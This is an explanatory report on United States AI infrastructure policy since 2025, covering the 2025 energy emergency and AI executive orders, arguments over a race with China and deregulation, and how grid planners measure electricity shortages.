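# Emergency and race claims in United States AI policy: data centers, energy and deregulation since 2025

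## The orders and plans of 2025, and the terms needed to read them

In 2025 the United States government treated building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and the power supply to run them, as an urgent national matter. President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office. Six months later his advisers published a plan to win what they called a race for AI dominance. The White House also ordered federal agencies to speed up permits, keep power plants running, license nuclear reactors faster and remove rules on AI.

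Officials justified the haste with two claims. The race claim is that the United States is in a contest with China over AI that it could lose by moving too slowly. The shortage claim is that electricity supply is, or soon will be, too small to meet demand, largely because of data centers. A national emergency, by contrast, is a formal presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 that makes special powers in other laws available. People often confuse the three. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (October 2025) attributed the declaration to the grid's inability to supply AI. The declaration is broader, and AI does not appear in it.

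### What an executive order can do

Most of the 2025 measures are executive orders, written directives that a president uses to manage the federal government. The Constitution does not mention them, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, traces their legal force to the president's own powers under Article II and to powers that Congress has delegated. A directive based on neither may express a policy, but it has no legal effect.

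A president can order the Secretary of Energy to use a power that a statute already gives the secretary, to use it sooner, or to put one kind of project ahead of another. But an executive order cannot amend the Clean Air Act, spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or repeal a state law. Each of Trump's 2025 orders on energy and AI ends with clauses under which agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations" and nobody gains a right to enforce it against the government in court. A developer whose data center permit arrives late therefore cannot sue on the basis of an order to speed up permitting.

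Opponents can still go to court, though usually by suing the agency that carries out the order. As Richards explained, the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging agency decisions, does not apply directly to the president. To decide whether the president may act at all, judges use Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. President Harry Truman had cited an emergency to take over steel mills during the Korean War, but no statute authorized him to do so, and the Court stopped him. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when Congress has ruled it out, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

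Orders are also easy to undo, because a later president can generally revoke them. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on the safe development of AI, and on July 23 he revoked Order 14141, Biden's order on AI data centers, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### Data centers, megawatts and gigawatts

The fullest definitions are in that second Biden order, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order defines a data center as a fixed facility that houses servers, storage devices and similar equipment and hosts information for other systems or users to access. An AI data center is one used mainly to develop or operate AI. The order also has a category for sites that can produce a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time.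 All these facilities supply compute, the amount of computation available for training and running models.

Trump's July order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), uses a different measure, electricity demand. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, which includes training models, running them (inference), simulation and generating artificial training data.

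A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A portable electric heater draws about 1,500 watts, so 100 megawatts would run about 67,000 of them at once. An American home draws a little more than 1,000 watts on average over the year, so a 100-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes, or a fair-sized city.

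One gigawatt is ten times that, equivalent to the use of about 800,000 homes and roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. All American nuclear plants had a combined capacity of about 100 gigawatts in 2024, according to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), so a one-gigawatt site would need about a hundredth of that capacity. The comparison with homes only gives a sense of scale, since households use most of their power at certain hours while a data center runs through the night. Utilities use the term "large load" for a very large customer that asks to connect to the grid.

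### The measures in order

On January 14, 2025, Biden signed Order 14141, asking the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites on federal land that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Six days later, Trump took office and signed Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (White House, 2025). On January 23, he signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), giving his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. He also told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's 2023 order that stood in the way of the new policy.

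The spring orders dealt with electricity. On April 8, Trump signed Executive Order 14262, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (White House, 2025). In it, he told the Department of Energy to speed up its section 202(c) orders, which are temporary orders under the Federal Power Act that make a power plant run or connect to the grid during an emergency. He also told the department to identify regions with too little generating capacity in reserve.

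On May 23 he signed four orders on nuclear energy. Order 14300 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license commercial reactors more quickly. The White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) covers reactors at military and Energy Department sites, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) covers experimental reactors, and *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025) covers fuel, finance and workers.

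The White House issued two documents on July 23. One was *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Order 14179 had called for. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, named its authors as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The other document was Order 14318, on data center permits.

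The last major measure of the year, Order 14365, concerned state law. Trump signed it on December 11, and the Federal Register (2025) published it five days later. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told his advisers to draft a bill to preempt such laws, meaning that federal law would override them. The bill was to leave state laws on some subjects in place, including child safety and data center infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms).

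| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2025 | Order 14141 (Biden): AI data centers on federal land | National security, competitiveness, clean energy; rivals already racing | Bound agencies until Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 |
| January 20, 2025 | Order 14156: energy emergency | Inadequate energy supply, high prices, an unreliable grid, hostile foreign actors | Declares a national emergency, which opens powers in other statutes |
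| January 23, 2025 | Order 14179: AI leadership | American "dominance" in AI | Binds agencies; no emergency |
| April 8, 2025 | Order 14262: the grid | Surging demand from AI data centers and factories | Binds agencies; cites the January emergency and relies on the Federal Power Act |
| May 23, 2025 | Orders 14299 to 14302: nuclear energy | Defense, energy independence, AI | Bind agencies, mainly under nuclear and defense laws; Order 14301 cites the emergency |
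| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | A race for global dominance in AI | None; a set of recommendations |
| July 23, 2025 | Order 14318: data center permits | National security, prosperity, technological lead | Binds agencies under ordinary permitting and land laws; no emergency |
| December 11, 2025 | Order 14365: state AI laws | A race with "adversaries"; the burden of 50 sets of rules | Binds federal agencies; cannot by itself cancel a state law |

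### Where the emergency is and where the race is

Read side by side, these texts do not contain a single declaration that AI is an emergency. That impression comes from combining them.

In Order 14156, the White House complained of high energy prices, dependence on foreign energy, attacks on energy infrastructure, and state and local policies in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The order does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "data center" or "China", and comes closest to AI in one sentence about the demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". Its instructions cover matters such as emergency permits for work in waters and wetlands, consultations over endangered species, and the sale of gasoline with more ethanol. It defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower, geothermal heat, biofuels and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power.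 The order is a general program for fuels, minerals and pipelines, and electricity for computing is at most one of its concerns.

Rising demand from AI was probably still one of the reasons for the declaration. On the day of the signing, Axios' *Trump's national energy emergency explained* (2025) quoted an incoming official, speaking anonymously at a briefing, who expected the declaration to cite that demand. The phrase about the next generation of technology looks like a remnant of that intention. But a briefing has no legal standing, and the president formally found that the country's energy supply was inadequate.

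Three days later, Order 14179 made "dominance" in AI official policy. The order does not mention energy or an emergency, or use the word "race". The White House introduced that word in the Action Plan, whose first sentence describes the country as being "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A few lines later, the plan summarizes Order 14179 as a call to keep that dominance "in this global race", a phrase that does not appear in the order.

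The plan also extends the AI race to the power supply. Its infrastructure section, reproduced in an archive of AI policy texts as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing grid, and presents reversing this trend as a condition of AI dominance. Yet the plan's proposals on permits and the grid do not invoke the energy emergency. The phrase "national emergency" appears elsewhere, in a proposal to give the military priority access to computing during a future conflict. The plan is not binding, since its stated objective is to set out "policy recommendations", and each one needs an order, a regulation, a budget or a statute to take effect.

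Order 14318 turned several of them into instructions on the same day. The order gives data centers faster treatment, but in it the White House described their rapid construction only as "a priority of my Administration," and the words "emergency" and "race" do not appear. The benefits go to Qualifying Projects, which are data centers or supporting projects that meet the order's tests for size, investment or national security. They come from existing law, such as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. An agency may exempt a class of actions from detailed NEPA review because they normally have no significant effect. These exemptions, called categorical exclusions, do not require an emergency, and Trump asked for new ones to cover data center work.

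The separation is not perfect, and the April grid order is the main exception. In it, the White House named the expansion of AI data centers as a cause of surging demand, and in the next paragraph cited the emergency declared in Order 14156 as a reason to use every available source of generation. The nuclear orders also overlap. In Order 14301, the White House quoted the January declaration and listed data centers among the future uses of advanced reactors. In Order 14299, it told the Energy Department to begin designating some AI data centers connected with the department's sites as "critical defense facilities", and asked for emergency permitting and NEPA procedures for reactors. In Order 14302, it listed the global AI race first among the new challenges that justified rebuilding the nuclear industry.

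By July the administration was presenting the emergency and race claims as one argument. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Sheet Grid Report July 2025* (2025) warned that without quick reform the country could not sustain enough data centers to win the AI "arms race". Commentators who merge the documents are therefore doing what the administration did. They are wrong only when they read the merged argument back into the declaration of January 20, or assume that the emergency is the basis for every later shortcut.

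### Why the difference matters

Congress has written many statutes with powers that become available only when a president declares a national emergency, and many of them require a particular type of declaration, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). In Order 14156, Trump expressly activated one such power, a military construction authority, for use by the Army. Otherwise he told agencies to find and use any lawful emergency authorities they had. Some of those have their own triggers. Section 202(c), for instance, has its own test for an emergency, which the Energy Department can apply whether or not the president has declared one.

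A finding that the country is in a race over AI does not make any of these powers available. Such a claim can persuade Congress to pass a law, and it can influence which existing powers officials use first and how hard they use them. The Federal Register text of the December order, for example, mentions the race in its opening paragraph, but the planned lawsuits against states must rest on the Constitution or existing federal law, and a judge will decide them on that basis. Likewise, a policy priority like the one in Order 14318 gets a project considered sooner, but the agency must still meet the conditions of whichever statute it is applying.

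How a court can review a particular shortcut depends on the statute officials used. If the statute requires an emergency, someone can ask a court whether there was one. If officials used an ordinary power and cited the race as a reason for hurrying, courts can check whether they stayed within that power, but whether the race is real is mostly a matter for evidence and politics.

### Haste before the emergency, and its renewal

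The push for speed began before the emergency declaration. In Order 14141, the Biden White House had already written of competitors who "are racing to take the lead" in AI, and had set a demanding timetable. The departments were to find their sites by the end of February 2025, and the White House aimed to have all construction permits in place by the end of that year and data centers operating by the end of 2027. Biden cited the general authority of his office and declared no emergency. He also attached conditions, including new clean generation to match the new demand, protection of consumers from higher energy costs, and security and risk evaluation for powerful models.

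The Biden and Trump administrations therefore shared a sense of urgency. On January 20, Trump added a formal emergency declaration and shifted the emphasis toward fossil fuels and nuclear power. In July, he revoked Biden's order along with its conditions.

A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. On January 12, 2026, Trump issued the notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (White House, 2026), which extends the emergency for one year beyond January 20, 2026, unless the president or Congress ends it sooner. The notice gives much the same reasons as before: inadequate supply, high prices, harmful state and local policies, and an unreliable grid. It replaces the sentence about the next generation of technology with a warning about "stalling technological innovation". It still does not mention AI, although officials had repeatedly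 tied the power supply to AI over the previous year.

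## The claim that the United States must win an AI race with China

In 2025, officials and companies used the race claim for more purposes than any other argument for moving quickly. They cited it when seeking power lines, reactors, copyright exemptions and an end to state AI laws. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, said in Transformer's 2026 history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

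To justify removing rules, the claim needs four premises:

1. A rival is close behind, or soon will be.
2. A short delay would cause a lasting loss.
3. Regulation is a major cause of delay.
4. The lost time would cost more than the lost safeguards.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as winning first and tidying up later. Someone who rejects any one of its four premises can accept the other three and still want safety rules. For example, a person might think that China is hostile and only months behind, but that a safety test takes two weeks and is worth the wait.

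Advocates of speed also used the word "regulation" for both the rules on construction (permits, environmental reviews and grid connections) and the rules on AI models (testing, disclosure and liability). A power line may take ten years to approve, but that is not evidence of how long a safety test delays a model.

### The speech, the submissions and the plan

Vice President JD Vance made this case early, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military, surveillance and propaganda purposes. In an extract published in Boston Global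 Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he called the United States the leader in AI and said that the administration "plans to keep it that way".

The White House asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. In OpenAI's response, its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. He cited as evidence R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, though he judged it at best equal to several American models.

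On this basis, Lehane asked for relief from state AI laws and liability protection for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the government. He also proposed exclusions from NEPA review for construction, including a "national security waiver", and priority for data center turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move some orders ahead of others. He used his strongest language on copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not. OpenAI was defending copyright lawsuits at the time, so federal support on copyright would have been valuable to it whatever China did.

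Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was calmer, stating that "our lead is not assured" and that "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google requested preemption of state laws on frontier models, faster permits, and copyright and privacy exceptions for publicly available data. It also wanted lighter export rules, arguing that the existing ones burdened American cloud providers, of which Google is one of the largest. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described the companies' comments as a mix of sensible energy proposals and long wishlists of laws and liabilities they hoped to escape.

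Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that the companies did not all draw the same conclusions from the race. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, endorsed American dominance and wanted barriers to deployment removed, but it also asked for a government able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China. Nvidia, which sells them, called such limits misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. The claim that America must win the race can support either position on chip sales, so it cannot settle that dispute, and the same may be true of disputes over regulation.

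The White House opened the July plan with a quotation from Trump, who called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement.

The politicians had something to gain too. A race gives a president a simple story and an opponent, and the industry that benefits from it donates generously. According to Transformer, Google's parent company Alphabet and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, had given $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and David Sacks had invested in several AI companies. Transformer also has interests of its own, and disclosed that its main funder supported research institutes that shaped President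 Biden's chip controls. These interests are a reason to look for evidence that does not come from the people making requests, but they do not make the race claim false.

### What winning would mean

The plan sets no date for winning the race. The year cited most often, 2030, comes from a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by then. Lehane turned this target into China's deadline for overtaking the United States.

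American officials instead described winning as a position to be maintained indefinitely. David Sacks defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning American chips, models and software. Rubio likewise wanted the world to keep running on American technology. Because a country can always lose such a position later, the race has no defined end, and nobody can say when the promised cleanup should begin or the suspended rules should return.

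For many people outside the administration, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out why its arrival might make a small lead permanent. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress depends on how good a developer's systems are rather than on how many human experts it employs. Better systems produce further improvements faster, so a developer with even a slight lead pulls away from everyone else. It then turns its advantage into weapons and industry that no rival can match. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, a term that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage large enough for world domination.

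On August 9, 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out, David Sacks, one of its three named authors, rejected that account. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full, he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" to predict a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind. He argued that the best models were clustering around similar scores and that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which should not happen in a take-off. He called AGI "overhyped". In the same post, he twice praised competition among American companies because it "helps America win the AI race". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post as a claim that power was spreading among competing models. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

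Sacks was consistent, but he gave up the best reason for thinking that a short delay would do lasting harm. If five American companies can overtake each other every few months, a Chinese company that moved ahead could presumably be overtaken too. The remaining contest is for customers and technical standards. Countries can lose those, sometimes for decades, but they lose them gradually, and a few weeks of testing before a model's release would seldom decide the outcome. Anyone who believes in a take-off has a much stronger argument for urgency, but must also take seriously the danger that the winner loses control of what it has built, which is a reason for caution.

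Sacks was describing the models of mid-2025, and he allowed that the situation could change. AI has since advanced too quickly for his assessment to settle whether a take-off will happen, but it does show that the administration's haste was not based on expecting one.

### The strongest case for the claim

The military argument does not depend on a take-off. AI already helps with intelligence analysis, hacking and planning, and a state with much better tools could find an opponent's forces or disable its networks first. Amadori and colleagues list other possibilities that advocates of racing take seriously, including coordinated drone swarms, missile defenses that undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that prevent a country from retaliating. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations similarly told the Security Council that military AI could greatly change how wars are fought.

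Some scholars add that a clear lead can prevent conflict. Abiri, who disagrees, traces this idea to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who held that when one side is much stronger, it does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research institute RAND, Sarah Kreps argued that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Amodei gave Congress a more practical version of the argument in 2023, saying that if the United States paused, it would hand its power to adversaries who do not share its values.

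The most concrete part of the case for a race with China is how much generating capacity China is building. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024, while the United States had added 51. If electricity limits how many data centers a country can run, that difference could eventually outweigh an American advantage in chips.

But the comparison is imperfect, because China's additions serve its whole economy, much of it heavy industry, and because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time. China built quickly largely by adding solar and wind, which is awkward for the administration because Trump's emergency order left them out.

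The argument about standards is that early sales can bring decades of business and some influence over how people use AI, because a government or company that builds its services on one country's chips and models finds it expensive to switch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Some evidence suggests that the contest is close. An essay published by the Lowy Institute in January 2026 noted that Chinese models had found customers abroad, including some American technology companies, because anyone can download and run them. However, Burrows argued in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that putting AI to work across an economy matters more than having a slightly better model. If he is right, the contest over standards is a stronger reason to sell and adopt AI faster than to race to train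 the next frontier model.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, grants that AI raises real security problems but asks whether deregulation would solve them on its advocates' own terms. He starts with what he calls the durable lead assumption, the belief that a burst of speed can produce a lead that rivals will not soon close.

Abiri's main evidence comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model led its nearest Chinese rival by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had far more money and computing power.

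| Measure | United States and China | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on the best chatbot | American lead of 9.3%, then 1.7% | January 2024, February 2025 | Abiri |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | American lead of 17.5 points, then 0.3 | End of 2023, end of 2024 | Abiri |
| MATH, competition mathematics | American lead of 24.3 points, then 1.6 | End of 2023, end of 2024 | Abiri |
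| AI computing capacity | American capacity about ten times China's | 2025 | Abiri |
| Private investment in AI | $109 billion against $9.3 billion | 2024 | Abiri |
| New electricity capacity, for all uses | 51 gigawatts against 429 | 2024 | OpenAI |

Abiri attributes the convergence to the many ways AI knowledge spreads. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so followers can reach last year's frontier cheaply. Developers openly released about two thirds of the major models of 2023. Researchers change jobs and take their know-how with them. According to Abiri, DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. He puts the cost of the training run at about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, but concedes that DeepSeek's full development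 costs were probably much higher.

These figures support a narrower conclusion than the one Abiri draws. Votes on chatbot answers measure what ordinary users like, and are weak evidence of who has the better tool for designing weapons or breaking into networks. By the end of 2024 the best models scored near the maximum on MMLU and MATH, and scores that high bunch together on any test, even when the underlying abilities differ. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep for their own use.

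In December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The gap had neither closed, as the 2024 trend suggested it would, nor grown into the kind of lead that racing is supposed to produce. The Lowy Institute essay described Chinese developers as in dogged pursuit, sometimes nearer and sometimes further back. China still had fewer advanced chips and much less capital than the United States, and Transformer cited specialists who think this shortage is one reason Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and practical uses.

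Lehane saw the narrowing gap as a reason to hurry, while Abiri thinks it shows that hurrying achieves little, because a lead that shrinks this fast was never going to last. They cannot both be fully right. If China caught up despite having a tenth of the computing power, removing American rules would probably not have stopped it. But if computing power does produce a lasting lead once models become good enough, the United States already has the advantage that matters.

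A defender of racing can reply that catching up has been easy while humans do the research and publish much of it, but would become hard if AI systems took over the work in secret. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who has criticized the race story at length, as finding it plausible that at some point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. The disagreement over durable leads is therefore mostly about take-off, which Sacks said was not happening.

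### How much regulation slows developers

Advocates of deregulation also assume that rules cause enough delay to affect the outcome. Sacks said at Davos in January 2026 that the country could lose the race with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). OpenAI had counted 781 state bills in March 2025. Neither number measures delay, because most bills never become law and those that fail don't slow anyone down.

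Abiri looks at regulation in other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut authorization time by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees, hire staff and work to deadlines. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration, and much less on its digital regulation.

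The drug and finance cases show that a well-staffed regulator works faster than a poor one, but not that a regulated firm moves faster than an unregulated one, which is the comparison that matters in a race. Abiri acknowledges the cases on the other side. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year by one estimate, and small banks suffered most. Abiri's conclusion that a rule's design matters more than its existence is reasonable, but he does not measure how much regulation would delay AI.

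China provides a more direct test because its developers have to follow binding rules, contrary to a common claim. Since 2023, companies have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. Later applicants often passed within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The rules did not prevent fast progress, since Chinese models closed most of the measured gap with American models during this period.

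The example is limited because Beijing dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the final version to help the industry, and much of what remains is meant to control political content. Abiri himself cites the softening as evidence that China also sacrifices regulation to the race. A defender of deregulation could therefore use China as support, since it loosened its rules when they threatened to slow companies down.

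Most of the delay seems to come from electricity supply and construction permits. In its submission, Google called a possible lack of new energy supply "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term", and Lehane complained that transmission lines can take ten years or more. Neither complaint was about safety tests. On this evidence, the premise is fairly strong for construction rules but weak for rules on models. Officials who cited the race against both kinds of rules were using the stronger case to make the weaker one seem credible.

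The argument continued in August 2026, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Whether speed makes a country safer

Finally, Abiri challenges the belief that winning the race would add more security than hasty deployment would remove. He groups the dangers by how soon they might arise, using a scheme that Amodei presented to the Senate in 2023.

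In the near term, Abiri focuses on fake news and fraud. In May 2023 a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and in 2024 the Justice Department described a Russian operation that used AI to help run fake social media accounts. Scholars most often propose labels that record where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. All three need law, because no company gains much by adopting them on its own. For the next few years, Abiri worries most about biological weapons, since models could supply expertise that only state laboratories used to have. In his long-term scenario, competitors rush to deploy systems that they cannot control.

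He makes a good case that some safeguards help a country whoever is ahead. A laboratory that screens its orders for synthetic DNA can stop attackers whether they use an American AI model or a Chinese one. Cutting such a safeguard to gain speed would be a bad trade-off, particularly since screening does not slow AI developers.

Abiri's own evidence about diffusion makes rules on the models themselves harder for him to defend. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and release theirs for anyone to download, a safeguard built into the American model delays a determined attacker only by those months. That delay can still give hospitals and software companies useful time to prepare. But his argument is strongest for defenses that do not depend on who built the model, or for rules that China also adopts. Whether a developer that is ahead would spend its lead on safety is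 a separate question that belongs with the effects of the build-out on AI risk.

The administration still supported safeguards in principle. The White House's online summary of the Action Plan includes research on AI control, a system for evaluating models, biosecurity, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Officials wanted the government to study these dangers but were much less willing to give it power over the companies. Abiri criticizes a more extreme doctrine than the one the White House published.

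### Whether China is running the same race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, challenged the race story on different grounds in The Wire China in 2025. They accept that the two countries are rivals but reject the strong version of the story, in which both governments are racing to AGI and the first to reach it wins permanently. In their account, American companies are racing one another to AGI and citing China as the reason, while the Chinese government is mainly trying to get AI into factories, offices and public services.

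They cite China's actions as well as its publications. Chinese leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a giant state project to build it. A Transformer article that draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state attempt would require. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said party leaders view the technology instrumentally, asking what it can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

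One reply is that important decisions in Beijing are secret, and as Abiri points out, scholars have to infer intentions from speeches and successive drafts of rules. Another is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company could do so without its government having planned it. Intentions can also change quickly, especially if Chinese leaders come to believe that American leaders are racing for dominance. And in 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, which suggests that he cares which country leads.

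These replies show that the United States cannot safely assume China will stay out of a race to AGI, but not that China has entered one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly treats the competition as real but doubts that it is a single decisive contest.

The claim that the two countries are in a race may also affect AI policy in both of them. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), in The Irish Times, reports that the historian Niall Ferguson thinks rivalry with China largely explains why the United States does not regulate the race among its own companies, and that the companies will stay uncontrolled until the two governments reach an agreement. By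 the spring of 2026, American and Chinese officials were considering formal talks on AI, according to Transformer.

### How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom justified their own build-outs

Other governments also expanded their AI infrastructure in 2025 and spoke of competition. In April, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and told the Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. He had a practical reason, since American export controls had cut China off from the best chips. The AI+ Initiative has more domestic aims, chiefly economic growth and help with an aging population. China's planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that Vance had earlier made the steam engine comparison in a speech in Paris. That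 comparison fits a technology that many countries adopt over decades better than it fits a race with one prize.

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan the same month. The plan aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and at least triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. The Commission mainly cited competitiveness, but also some worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. It asked companies how to make the EU's AI Act less burdensome, particularly for small firms, though the Act stayed in force. The United Kingdom had adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, which the government justified mainly by the promise of economic growth. The plan created "AI growth zones" with easier planning approval. British ministers also put off a general AI bill, partly because they feared that strict rules would drive investors away.

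The European Union, Britain and China do not appear to have declared an emergency to build or power data centers. The European Commission worked through funding and proposed legislation, and the British government through planning policy. Chinese leaders already direct land, credit and grid investment through state planning, so they have little need for special powers. The European and British examples show that a government can believe it is falling behind and still use its ordinary laws. They are weaker evidence that ordinary laws are fast enough, because the United States was already ahead of both in building data centers when Trump declared his energy emergency.

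## The claim that electricity is running short

The claim that electricity is running short gave the administration a reason to treat the power supply for data centers as an emergency. Grid planners have measured the adequacy of supply for decades and publish new figures several times a year, so this claim is easier to test than the race claim, which gave the administration a reason to build data centers quickly.

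The claim that electricity is running short conflates several issues. Demand can grow quickly in a country with plenty of power plants, and one region can run short while its neighbors have power to spare. A shortage forecast for 2030 can also be serious without being an emergency today.

### How planners judge whether supply is adequate

Planners start from peak demand, the most electricity that customers will draw at any one moment, usually on a hot summer afternoon or a freezing winter morning. Some plants always break down and forecasts are never exact, so a region needs more capacity than its expected peak. Planners call the excess the reserve margin and express it as a share of the peak:

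reserve margin = (dependable capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A region with 115 gigawatts of dependable capacity and a peak of 100 gigawatts has a reserve margin of 15%.

It is harder to decide how much of a plant's capacity is dependable. A solar farm produces nothing after dark, and a gas plant can lose its fuel supply in a freeze. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, describe a common solution. Planners add a plant to a computer model of the grid, then raise demand in every hour until the risk of an outage returns to its original level. If a 100-megawatt solar farm allows the region to serve 40 megawatts more at the same risk, it counts as 40 megawatts of dependable capacity.

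The reserve margin covers only the peak. To estimate how often a region would run short over a whole year, planners simulate every hour under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, then average the number of hours in which demand exceeds supply to get the expected number of outage hours. Since the 1960s, North American planners have commonly allowed shortages on one day in ten years, which the Energy Department converts to 2.4 hours a year. An hour counts the same whether the region is short by one megawatt or by 10,000, so planners also estimate the share of demand that would go unmet.

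### One data center, three requests

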